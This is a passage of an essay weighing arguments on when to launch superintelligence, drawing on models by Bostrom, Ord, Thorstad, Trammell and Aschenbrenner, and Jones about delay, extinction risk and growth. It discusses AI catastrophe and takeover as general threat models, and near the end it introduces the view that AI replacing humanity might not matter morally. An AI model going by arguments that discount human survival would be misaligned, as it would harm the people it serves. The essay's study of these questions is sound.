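The number of lives per second has dropped out of this calculation. It multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally, so the tradeoff depends only on how long the future would last. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the online reference entry *astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay.)

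People don't have to be utilitarians to accept Bostrom's conclusion. It also holds for those who value knowledge, friendship or noble character, provided they think an additional good life matters however many others there are, and matters about as much if it comes later. The second condition is important because, at the 3 percent yearly discount rate in Bostrom's 2026 models, a billion-year future is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival justifies only four months of delay.

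In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues against discounting well-being merely because it comes later. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to someone else. Most moral philosophers also reject such discounting, but Bostrom's argument for patience fails for anyone who discounts at 3 percent, even if they count every future generation.

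### An OK outcome

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) turned his conclusion into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*. Under this rule, people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. For superintelligence, that means waiting as long as further delay improves the odds at all.

The rule is weak because it treats a mediocre future and a wonderful one as equally OK. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but lock in authoritarian rule, making the whole future 5 percent less valuable. If the best future is worth 100, the world government gives us 95, whereas leaving things alone gives us an expected 99. Under Maxipok, we should still choose the world government.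 MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless.

A long moratorium might need a powerful enforcer, which might never give up its power. Waiting would sacrifice almost none of the value of a billion-year future, but if the enforcer permanently made that future 5 percent less valuable, the loss would outweigh an increase in humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 84 percent. Haste could also do permanent damage, since people who build a superintelligence in a hurry could lock in bad values without killing anyone.

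### Does progress bring the end closer?

Bostrom assumes that the stars will burn out whether or not anyone is using them, so every year of delay is a year lost. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers what happens if the end of humanity has no fixed date. He imagines advancing every kind of progress, from science and the economy to moral norms, by one year.

Plotted over time, the value of each year forms a curve that rises as life improves. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and advancing progress shifts the curve to the left. The effect is easiest to see with a very short future, in which humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

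| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Progress a year sooner, end date fixed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| Progress a year sooner, end a year sooner too | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |
| Progress a year later, end date fixed | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| Progress a year later, end a year later too | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |

If an asteroid will hit at the end of the fifth year, faster progress replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 6. But if progress leads to an invention that kills everyone, people skip the year worth 1 and reach the invention sooner. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

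Ord argues that historians who show how much progress has improved people's lives have not shown that hastening it is good. He does not argue that progress is bad. In his view, whether hastening it is good depends on how humanity will end. Progress does not change when asteroids, supervolcanoes or the death of the sun would end humanity, but faster progress probably brings nuclear war and the exhaustion of resources sooner. The fossil record suggests that natural causes have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity per century, so they are unlikely to do so soon.

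Even a small chance that humanity's end date is fixed could justify haste. Advancing progress by a year always loses a year at today's value, but if the end date is fixed, it also adds a year at the final value. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile on average when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 percent. Ord thinks this is a promising way to save the case for progress.

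A failed launch of the singularity would end humanity, and faster progress would bring that end sooner. A successful launch might let people flourish until the stars burn out, a date that doesn't depend on progress. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is the same whenever the launch happens, and that years after a successful launch are ten times as good as years now. Launching a year sooner is then better on average unless the probability of catastrophe is above 90 percent. People who care about every future generation therefore have a reason to hurry, if hurrying leaves the risk unchanged. But in a future lasting a billion years, raising the risk by less than one in a billion would cancel the gain from launching a year sooner.

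Ord's trajectory framework explains why the reason to hurry is easily outweighed. The gain from a one-year advance depends on how good the first and last years are, and is no larger if humanity lasts a billion years than if it lasts a million, while the gain from survival grows with every year that follows. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent raises the expected value of the whole future by 1.25 percent. By comparison, if humanity would last a million years at a fairly steady level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival.

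Ord thinks the improvement in survival looks much easier, since advancing all of civilization by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in during a year. That part of the comparison is less convincing for AI, because a few companies and governments might be able to bring superintelligence forward by a year, which might then bring forward much of the rest of progress.

A permanent speed-up would be worth far more than a one-time advance. If people achieved in every 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101, they would get further and further ahead, and the benefit would grow with the length of the future. But Ord points out that if a speed-up would have happened anyway, causing it sooner is only an advance. He gives the example of farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable if it was possible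 at all. If he was right, then even if superintelligence permanently sped up progress, hurrying it would gain only the years between the early date and the later one.

### Objections to Ord's argument

When Ord posted his essay online, one reader suggested that skipping a year like the present might be an improvement, if the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives and progress will eventually end factory farming. Ord agreed that this could well be correct, but said it is very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think that life today is good.

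Another reader doubted that anyone could advance all progress at once, because in practice people can speed up only particular kinds, some of which make humanity safer. Ord replied that if advancing everything is bad but advancing some parts is good, then advancing the other parts is probably even worse, and those may include much of science and technology. His reply does not settle whether AI is one of the harmful parts, because AI could help people make both weapons and defenses.

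Others argued that a society that stops progressing will start to decline, perhaps within decades, and become easier to destroy. Ord allows for this in his essay, because he compares faster progress with slower progress, not with no progress. Most other research would continue during a pause on superintelligence, so the objection applies mainly to a much broader halt.

The most skeptical reader thought that the effects of anything we do now fade to almost nothing within a few centuries, so a one-year advance would not last. Ord answered that civilization has its own internal clock, so if people had reached the knowledge and institutions of the year 1000 in 999, he would expect them to have reached those of 2025 in 2024. Another suggestion was that quality of life will eventually level off, making an early start unimportant in the long run. Ord replied that if the plateau is high enough, an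 extra year there could still be worth a great deal. He thought a plateau would make safety more important than progress but would not show whether progress is good.

### If the danger never ends

Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years only if humanity also survives later dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people who think we live in very dangerous times can assume this. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts the utilitarian premises and supposes that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity then survives for an average of (1 − r)/r centuries, which is only 4 if r is 20 percent but 999 if r is 0.1 percent.

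If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, their chance of surviving it rises by two percentage points. Survival gives them this century and an average of four more, so the cut is worth 2 percent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk had started at 2 percent, cutting it by a tenth would have removed only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would have been worth 50 centuries, so the cut would still have been worth a tenth of a century.

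This is surprising because people usually cite high estimates of risk to show how important safety is. In Thorstad's model, removing a given fraction of the risk is worth the same however high the risk is, and removing a single percentage point is worth less in a more dangerous world. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but not enough to restore the astronomical numbers when risk is high. If people spread through space so that the value of a century grows with the cube of time, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth about 60 of our centuries. If the risk were 0.02 percent, cutting it by a tenth would be worth 75 billion of our centuries.

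Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. Choosing when to launch superintelligence is a different problem, because a short future also leaves less time to enjoy its benefits. The table applies his assumption of constant risk to that choice. The assumptions are that the risk is the same before and after the launch, every year after a successful launch is equally good, and the years spent waiting have no value of their own.

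| Risk of extinction per century | Average length of the future | Delay worth accepting to reduce launch risk by 1 percentage point | Reduction in launch risk that offsets a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 years | 4.5 years | 0.22 percentage points |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 0.001 percentage points |
| None for a billion years, then certain extinction | 1 billion years | 10 million years | 0.0000001 percentage points |

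These figures assume that a successful launch is almost certain. A higher probability of catastrophe reduces the expected loss from delay. Even in the most dangerous case, the break-even figure is less than a third of the 0.75 percentage points needed when only people now alive count. Thorstad's argument could give a donor reason to buy mosquito nets instead of funding AI safety, but it gives a developer much less reason to hurry. It does rule out delays of thousands of years for small improvements.

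### The time of perils

The stakes become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough not to. On this view, if we get through this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

Thorstad shows that the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be tiny. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life afterward, has good reason to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as good as our own.

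| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united, but Thorstad calculates that if countries that each hold at least 5 percent of the world's people united, safety would become at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A superintelligence that took over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too.

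In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This possibility is the most important one for the timing of the singularity. If a successful launch would bring lasting safety, humanity's future could be very long, and making the launch succeed would be as valuable as Bostrom thought.

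But each year of waiting would then carry its own risk of extinction, about 0.22 percent if the risk before the launch is 20 percent a century. To offset that, a year's delay would have to reduce the launch risk by up to 0.22 percentage points, rather than by one ten-millionth of a point. The hypothesis that makes safety so valuable can therefore also make delay dangerous, depending on how large the other risks are and whether superintelligence would remove them.

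### How large will the future be?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also disputes how people count future lives. In 2013, Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a population of a billion for another billion years, with each person living a century, for a total of 10^16 lives. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but Bostrom treats a small reduction in risk as a chance of saving the entire billion years.

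A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive each one. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 percent. Our generation might make one launch safer by delaying it, but the full benefit would depend on later generations keeping the risk that low for all ten million centuries.

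Ignoring other dangers can also make a safety project look much cheaper than it is. In one version of an estimate for a $250 billion program against biological catastrophes, saving a year of life cost $18 to $50. Thorstad reworks the estimate to include a 20 percent total risk per century and assumes that the program helps only in the present century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

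It is also unsafe to assume that people will fill the space available. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, and in many countries they have well below the two or so needed to keep the population steady. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. On a simple count of lives, a fatal launch would then end or prevent up to 38 billion, including those of everyone now alive. The 62 million deaths during a year's delay would be about 0.16 percent of that. Counting even this small future therefore favors more caution than counting only the living.

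The projection assumes that people will go on ageing, dying and having children much as they do now, so it is a poor guide to life after the singularity. It is more useful as a warning against treating the number of people a galaxy could support as a forecast of how many will live there. Thorstad adds that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill the available space far more readily than humans would.

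### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. The gamble saves 10,000 lives on average, so anyone who maximizes expected value must let the 1,000 people die. Many philosophers call this reasoning *fanatical*, since a large enough prize can justify almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the prize is. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold.

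The fanaticism objection limits how far Bostrom's argument for safety can go. Without it, people might have to extend a moratorium for another century, while billions of people died, to remove a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk. But delaying a launch for a year to lower the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent is not fanatical. People take a one in 100 chance seriously when they buy insurance or decide whether to have surgery.

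Arguments for haste can be fanatical too, because they can rely on large numbers in much the same way. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers someone who cares only about people now alive, and supposes that those people have a 1 percent chance of living long enough to take part in settling space. He writes that if they might enjoy billions of years of life, the benefit could make up for the low probability. Someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, while a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety if the two conflict.

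### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

A more basic difficulty is that we rarely know what our actions will lead to. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and the government might have been bad anyway. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. Shifting the date of the singularity would change who builds it, who is in power at the time and who is later born, with consequences nobody can trace.

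Defenders of Bostrom's argument reply that extinction is an exception because it could happen soon and could not be undone, so people need to predict only the next few decades to know that preventing it matters. Thorstad answers that even careful writers have overlooked major factors, such as background risk and falling birth rates, and have probably missed others. These omissions are a good reason to distrust any exact figure for the value of safety, but a weaker reason to doubt that extinction would be worse than a year's delay. Even if Bostrom's estimate were millions of times too high, reducing launch risk by one percentage point would still be worth more than avoiding that delay.

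The reader who told Ord that all effects fade within centuries said this was true even of preventing extinction, partly because he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. If that were right, a delay could remove almost no risk in that time. He and advocates of delay therefore disagree largely about how dangerous the coming years are, which people can investigate without knowing anything about the far future.

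Cluelessness is most damaging when people don't know whether delay would make the launch safer. A year's delay might give researchers time to improve the system's safety, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead. If people cannot tell which is more likely, the size of the future doesn't help them choose, because it raises the stakes equally in both directions. The deaths from disease during that year are much easier to predict.

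## Could faster progress lower the total risk to humanity?

While people wait for superintelligence, they remain exposed to disease and to the risk that humanity will destroy itself first. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry in 1998 because of the second danger. If a successful launch would end the threat of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, a delay that makes AI safer could still leave humanity less likely to survive overall. Some economists go further and argue that technological progress in general makes humanity safer in the long run, even though it keeps producing new threats.

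### State risk and transition risk

Nuclear war is mostly a *state risk*, a danger that builds up the longer the world stays in a certain condition. As long as several countries keep large arsenals, every year brings another chance of war. Launching superintelligence is mostly a *transition risk*, because the danger comes from the launch itself. Waiting always adds state risk, but it reduces a transition risk only if people use the time to prepare.

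Suppose that war and engineered pandemics together have a constant 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. Launching a superintelligent AI today would carry a 50 percent risk of doing so, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, and a successful launch ends all further danger. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of launch risk and adds 0.1 points of background risk, so it clearly lowers the total. After 30 years, the launch risk is about 2 percent, and another year removes only 0.2 points. After about 38 years, the launch risk is 0.94 percent and another year removes about as much risk as it adds, so waiting longer no longer lowers the total risk.

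More generally, let h be the yearly background risk and p(t) the launch risk after t years. Humanity's chance of surviving both is e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)), which keeps rising as long as

−p′(t) > h × (1 − p(t))

The left side is the rate at which preparation reduces the launch risk. The right side is the rate at which the background danger destroys humanity in cases where the launch would have succeeded. If the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r, people should launch when that risk reaches h/(h + r).

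Bostrom's threshold for people now alive has almost the same form, but uses an individual's annual chance of dying, which he puts at 2.5 percent, instead of humanity's 0.1 percent. This is why the best time to launch comes at a 19 percent risk in his worked example and at less than 1 percent in this one.

| Yearly background risk | Yearly fall in launch risk (50% today) | Best delay | Launch risk by then | Risk of a background catastrophe while waiting |
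|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 10% | 71 years | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 38 years | 0.9% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 17 years | 9% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 170 years | 9% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 3 months | 50% | 0.2% |

The case for hurrying is therefore strong only if the background risk is high and progress on safety is slow. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction might hurry when humanity as a whole should wait. By the same formula, it would launch at a risk of 9 percent.

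The model also implies that a launch with a 99 percent risk is better than relinquishment, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway. This holds only if the years before the launch have no value, and at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last a thousand years on average. The conclusion also assumes that only superintelligence can reduce the background risk, although people could, for example, dismantle nuclear weapons.

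### Which danger should come first?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison with rough estimates of the actual risks. It gives a 50 percent risk for launching in 2022 and a guess that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add up to about 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and a thousand years of waiting would add only about 3 percentage points.

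The paper's strongest argument for haste is that an aligned superintelligence, if it arrived first, could help people survive other dangerous technologies that are still to come. If it arrived last, people would have to survive all of them without its help and then survive its launch. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI.

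But an 8 percent risk over a century averages less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If the guess about alignment research is right, a year's delay still removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. The case for haste would be stronger if safety work were far less productive than the paper assumes, or if most of the other risk fell within a few years, perhaps because the tools for making new pathogens suddenly became cheap. Both possibilities are hard to rule out, since nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes.

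*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends *differential development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If governments delayed the riskiest biotechnology along with superintelligence, people could work on alignment for longer without facing engineered pandemics first. However, this would take a great deal of coordination, according to the paper.

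### Passing through danger quickly

The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner consider the speed of technology as a whole. The December 2025 revision of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Citing a January 2026 version of that paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI. Gan notes that slower progress adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged unless safety research reduces it.

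The simplest model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set out in full, contains only state risk. The yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, and people move through the levels in a fixed order. Total risk is the sum, over every level, of the yearly risk there multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA

Here h(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which people pass through that level. The chance of survival is e^(−X).

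Suppose humanity has to pass through three ten-year stages, with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent, before it reaches safety. The total risk is about 5 percent. If everything happened twice as fast, people would reach the most dangerous stage after five years instead of ten, and might well think the faster pace had made the world more dangerous. But they would spend half as long in each stage, so the total risk would be about 2.5 percent.

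In this model, stopping is the worst choice. If people stayed in the first stage forever, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, they would have only an even chance of lasting 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If they repeated the century often enough, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

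Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if no level of technology is ever safe enough, acceleration cannot make a catastrophe more likely, because one is certain at any speed. But acceleration can make the catastrophe happen sooner, which is the loss Ord describes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out this loss because they measure only the chance that humanity survives indefinitely, so a certain catastrophe in 50 years counts the same as one in 5,000 years.

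Aschenbrenner argued in an earlier version of his argument that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought this would fail if the peak of danger was high enough. Within the model, however, a higher peak is a stronger reason to pass it quickly. The argument fails if people can lower the peak by preparing before they reach it, which advocates of delay hope to do with AI.

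### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The first model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection, for example. The yearly risk is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and k is a constant. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that became twice as productive could keep its old standard of living, spend everything else on safety and end up with half the risk.

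Whether people would choose to do this depends on how much they still want to consume, which economists represent with a number, γ. (Bostrom uses the same symbol for how quickly additional years of life lose value.) If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so even infinite wealth could improve life only up to a limit. When γ is above 1, people who are already rich gain little from consuming more but would lose a great deal by dying, so they become willing to give up a lot for safety.

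Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an *existential risk Kuznets curve*. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to want clean air. Existential risk likewise rises while people are poor enough to accept dangerous technologies for growth, and falls as they spend more on safety. This would explain why humanity might be in a temporary time of perils.

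Acceleration now gets people through the dangerous period sooner and, by offering the prospect of a better future, gives them more reason to protect it in the meantime. But if γ is 1 or less, even the best policy does not reduce the yearly risk fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets γ at 1.5. In this simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent in around 25 years, and then falls toward zero. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

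The gain is small, averaging 0.07 percentage points per year of acceleration. If getting superintelligence a year earlier left less time for alignment and so raised the launch risk by even 0.1 percentage points, the gain would roughly disappear. The 2022 paper on timelines guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point.

In the model, the planner also spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing, and say that changing it would not affect the long-run result. But that result is little reassurance if superintelligence arrives before people become willing to pay for safety.

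### Does the argument apply to AI?

The result for state risk requires every technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the result fails. Suppose risk rises with the level of technology but falls over time, because people develop safeguards at a pace that does not depend on how fast the technology advances. Speeding up the technology alone can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI resembles this example if alignment research takes a fixed number of years however capable the systems are. If more capable AI can do much of the alignment research, alignment might speed up along with capabilities, and the example would fit less well.

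The case for acceleration is also weaker for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat new technologies as a series of experiments, and use ζ for how steeply the yearly risk rises with their pace. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time the experiments take.

| How steeply risk rises with pace (ζ) | Effect of doubling the pace on total risk, if safety policy stays the same |
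|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 2 | Doubles |

When ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk however quickly it is made, so making the same advances sooner does not change the total risk. ζ might well be higher for AI, because developers learn from each system's failures, and each step becomes more dangerous if they train the next system before they have understood the last.

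Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, once people are already giving up consumption for safety, acceleration reduces transition risk in more cases if safety policy is good. This is partly because, in their model, one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for dangerous pathogens works that way because it can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Alignment research probably includes both kinds of measure. A general method for detecting deception could help every developer, but each new system would still need its own tests.

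The revision keeps this qualification. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business publication 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate may then be finite, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. That does not follow, because the safest growth rate can be positive and still slower than the current one.

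Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against using their paper to oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They single out Andreessen's manifesto, saying their paper gives no reason to think that people should never give up much consumption for safety. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the paper's 2024 version, nevertheless ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

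Actual safety policy also falls well short of the planner's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this greatly understates the total by leaving out the cost of regulation. In AI, competition could make the problem worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, companies will race to build human-level AI even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. Greater wealth might make citizens want more safety, but it also makes the prize in such a race larger.

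Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version of the model. According to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, he said it made existential risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology too, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

### Is stopping really dangerous?

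Other things can change even if technology stays the same, though people who defend a halt sometimes assume otherwise. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives nuclear power as an example. Demand for electricity kept growing, and countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal instead, though opponents of nuclear plants had not set out to promote it.

A permanent halt to all technological progress would probably be fatal eventually, but at a state risk of 0.003 percent a year, humanity would last more than 30,000 years on average. A halt would also prevent people from inventing the technologies that Ord expects to cause much of this century's risk.

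This matters even less for a temporary delay. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year halt to everything would add about 1 percentage point of risk. A pause on superintelligence alone would let other research continue, including work on vaccines and on dangerous biotechnology.

### How much growth is extinction worth?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how speed affects the risk to human survival, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of that risk people should accept for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and a single planner who decides how long to run it. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

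Jones estimates that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore carries an expected loss of 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the planner should switch the AI on. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to annual consumption, and the planner should switch the AI off once that value reaches ten times annual consumption.

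How soon that happens depends on γ:

| Diminishing returns to consumption (γ) | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterward | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If γ is 1, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. If γ is 2, life today is already six-sevenths as good as unlimited wealth could make it, so the planner has little to gain by taking the risk. If γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the run lasts about eight years and the total risk is about 8 percent.

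Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the result depends on them as much as on γ. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, each year of running the AI brings a loss equal to 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, so the planner should never switch it on for any of these values of γ.

Poor people have more reason to take the gamble because additional consumption benefits them more. If γ is 2, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 percent, and someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent. Rich countries are developing most of the leading AI systems, so by this reasoning the people who would gain most from the extra growth have little control over the decision.

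The Jones model is less useful for deciding how fast to go. Growth and danger arrive together in the model, so "40 years" measures how far to take the technology. The total risk would be the same whether people covered that distance in 20 years or 80. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, Jones assumes that ζ is 1.

### When AI also makes people live longer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch and calculates the highest risk the planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones compares AI that raises growth to 10 percent with AI that immediately produces infinite consumption. He also considers versions of both that halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

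| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the existential risk worth taking, but longer life raises it a lot. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both affect whether people are alive, and that its value does not shrink as people get richer. He discounts future years at 1 percent, so halving a 1 percent death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This makes a life worth a third more, enough to justify a 25 percent risk of losing it.

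*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that when γ is above 1, faster growth hardly increases the risk worth taking. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mostly on medical benefits. Like Bostrom's case, it depends on whether superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives.

Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI brings only wealth and γ is 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a catastrophe would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Every later generation would benefit from living longer, and since Jones holds the birth rate constant, the population would also grow faster forever.

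This last result should not persuade many people with an impersonal view to hurry. Jones compares launching AI now with a future in which the death rate never improves. If a safer launch 50 years later would also halve the death rate, future generations would lose only 50 years of the benefit by waiting, and they would be far more likely to exist. Jones notes that he leaves out safety work and that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Like Bostrom, he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, but he accepts that many would want a stricter limit on extinction risk.

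### Paying to reduce the risk

Besides delaying superintelligence, people could spend money to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. If the danger would arrive within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of national output every year, depending on how much the money reduced the risk.

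In most of the cases that Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of output a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. By comparison, Jones estimates that Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of output during the COVID pandemic, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

The result depends heavily on whether spending can reduce the risk. Valuing a life at $10 million helps us calculate how much a reduction in risk is worth, but not whether doubling the number of alignment researchers would achieve one. Where spending would reduce risk as much as delay, it has a clear moral advantage, because nobody has to wait longer for a cure.

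## Would it matter morally if AI replaced humanity?

A superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave it empty. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* justifies long delays only if a catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's potential value. If the AI's civilization were full of worthwhile lives, much of that value might survive.

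Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has made this point against longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among our most important moral tasks. Barnett thinks their case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, though they usually present it as a simple utilitarian calculation.

### Barnett's argument

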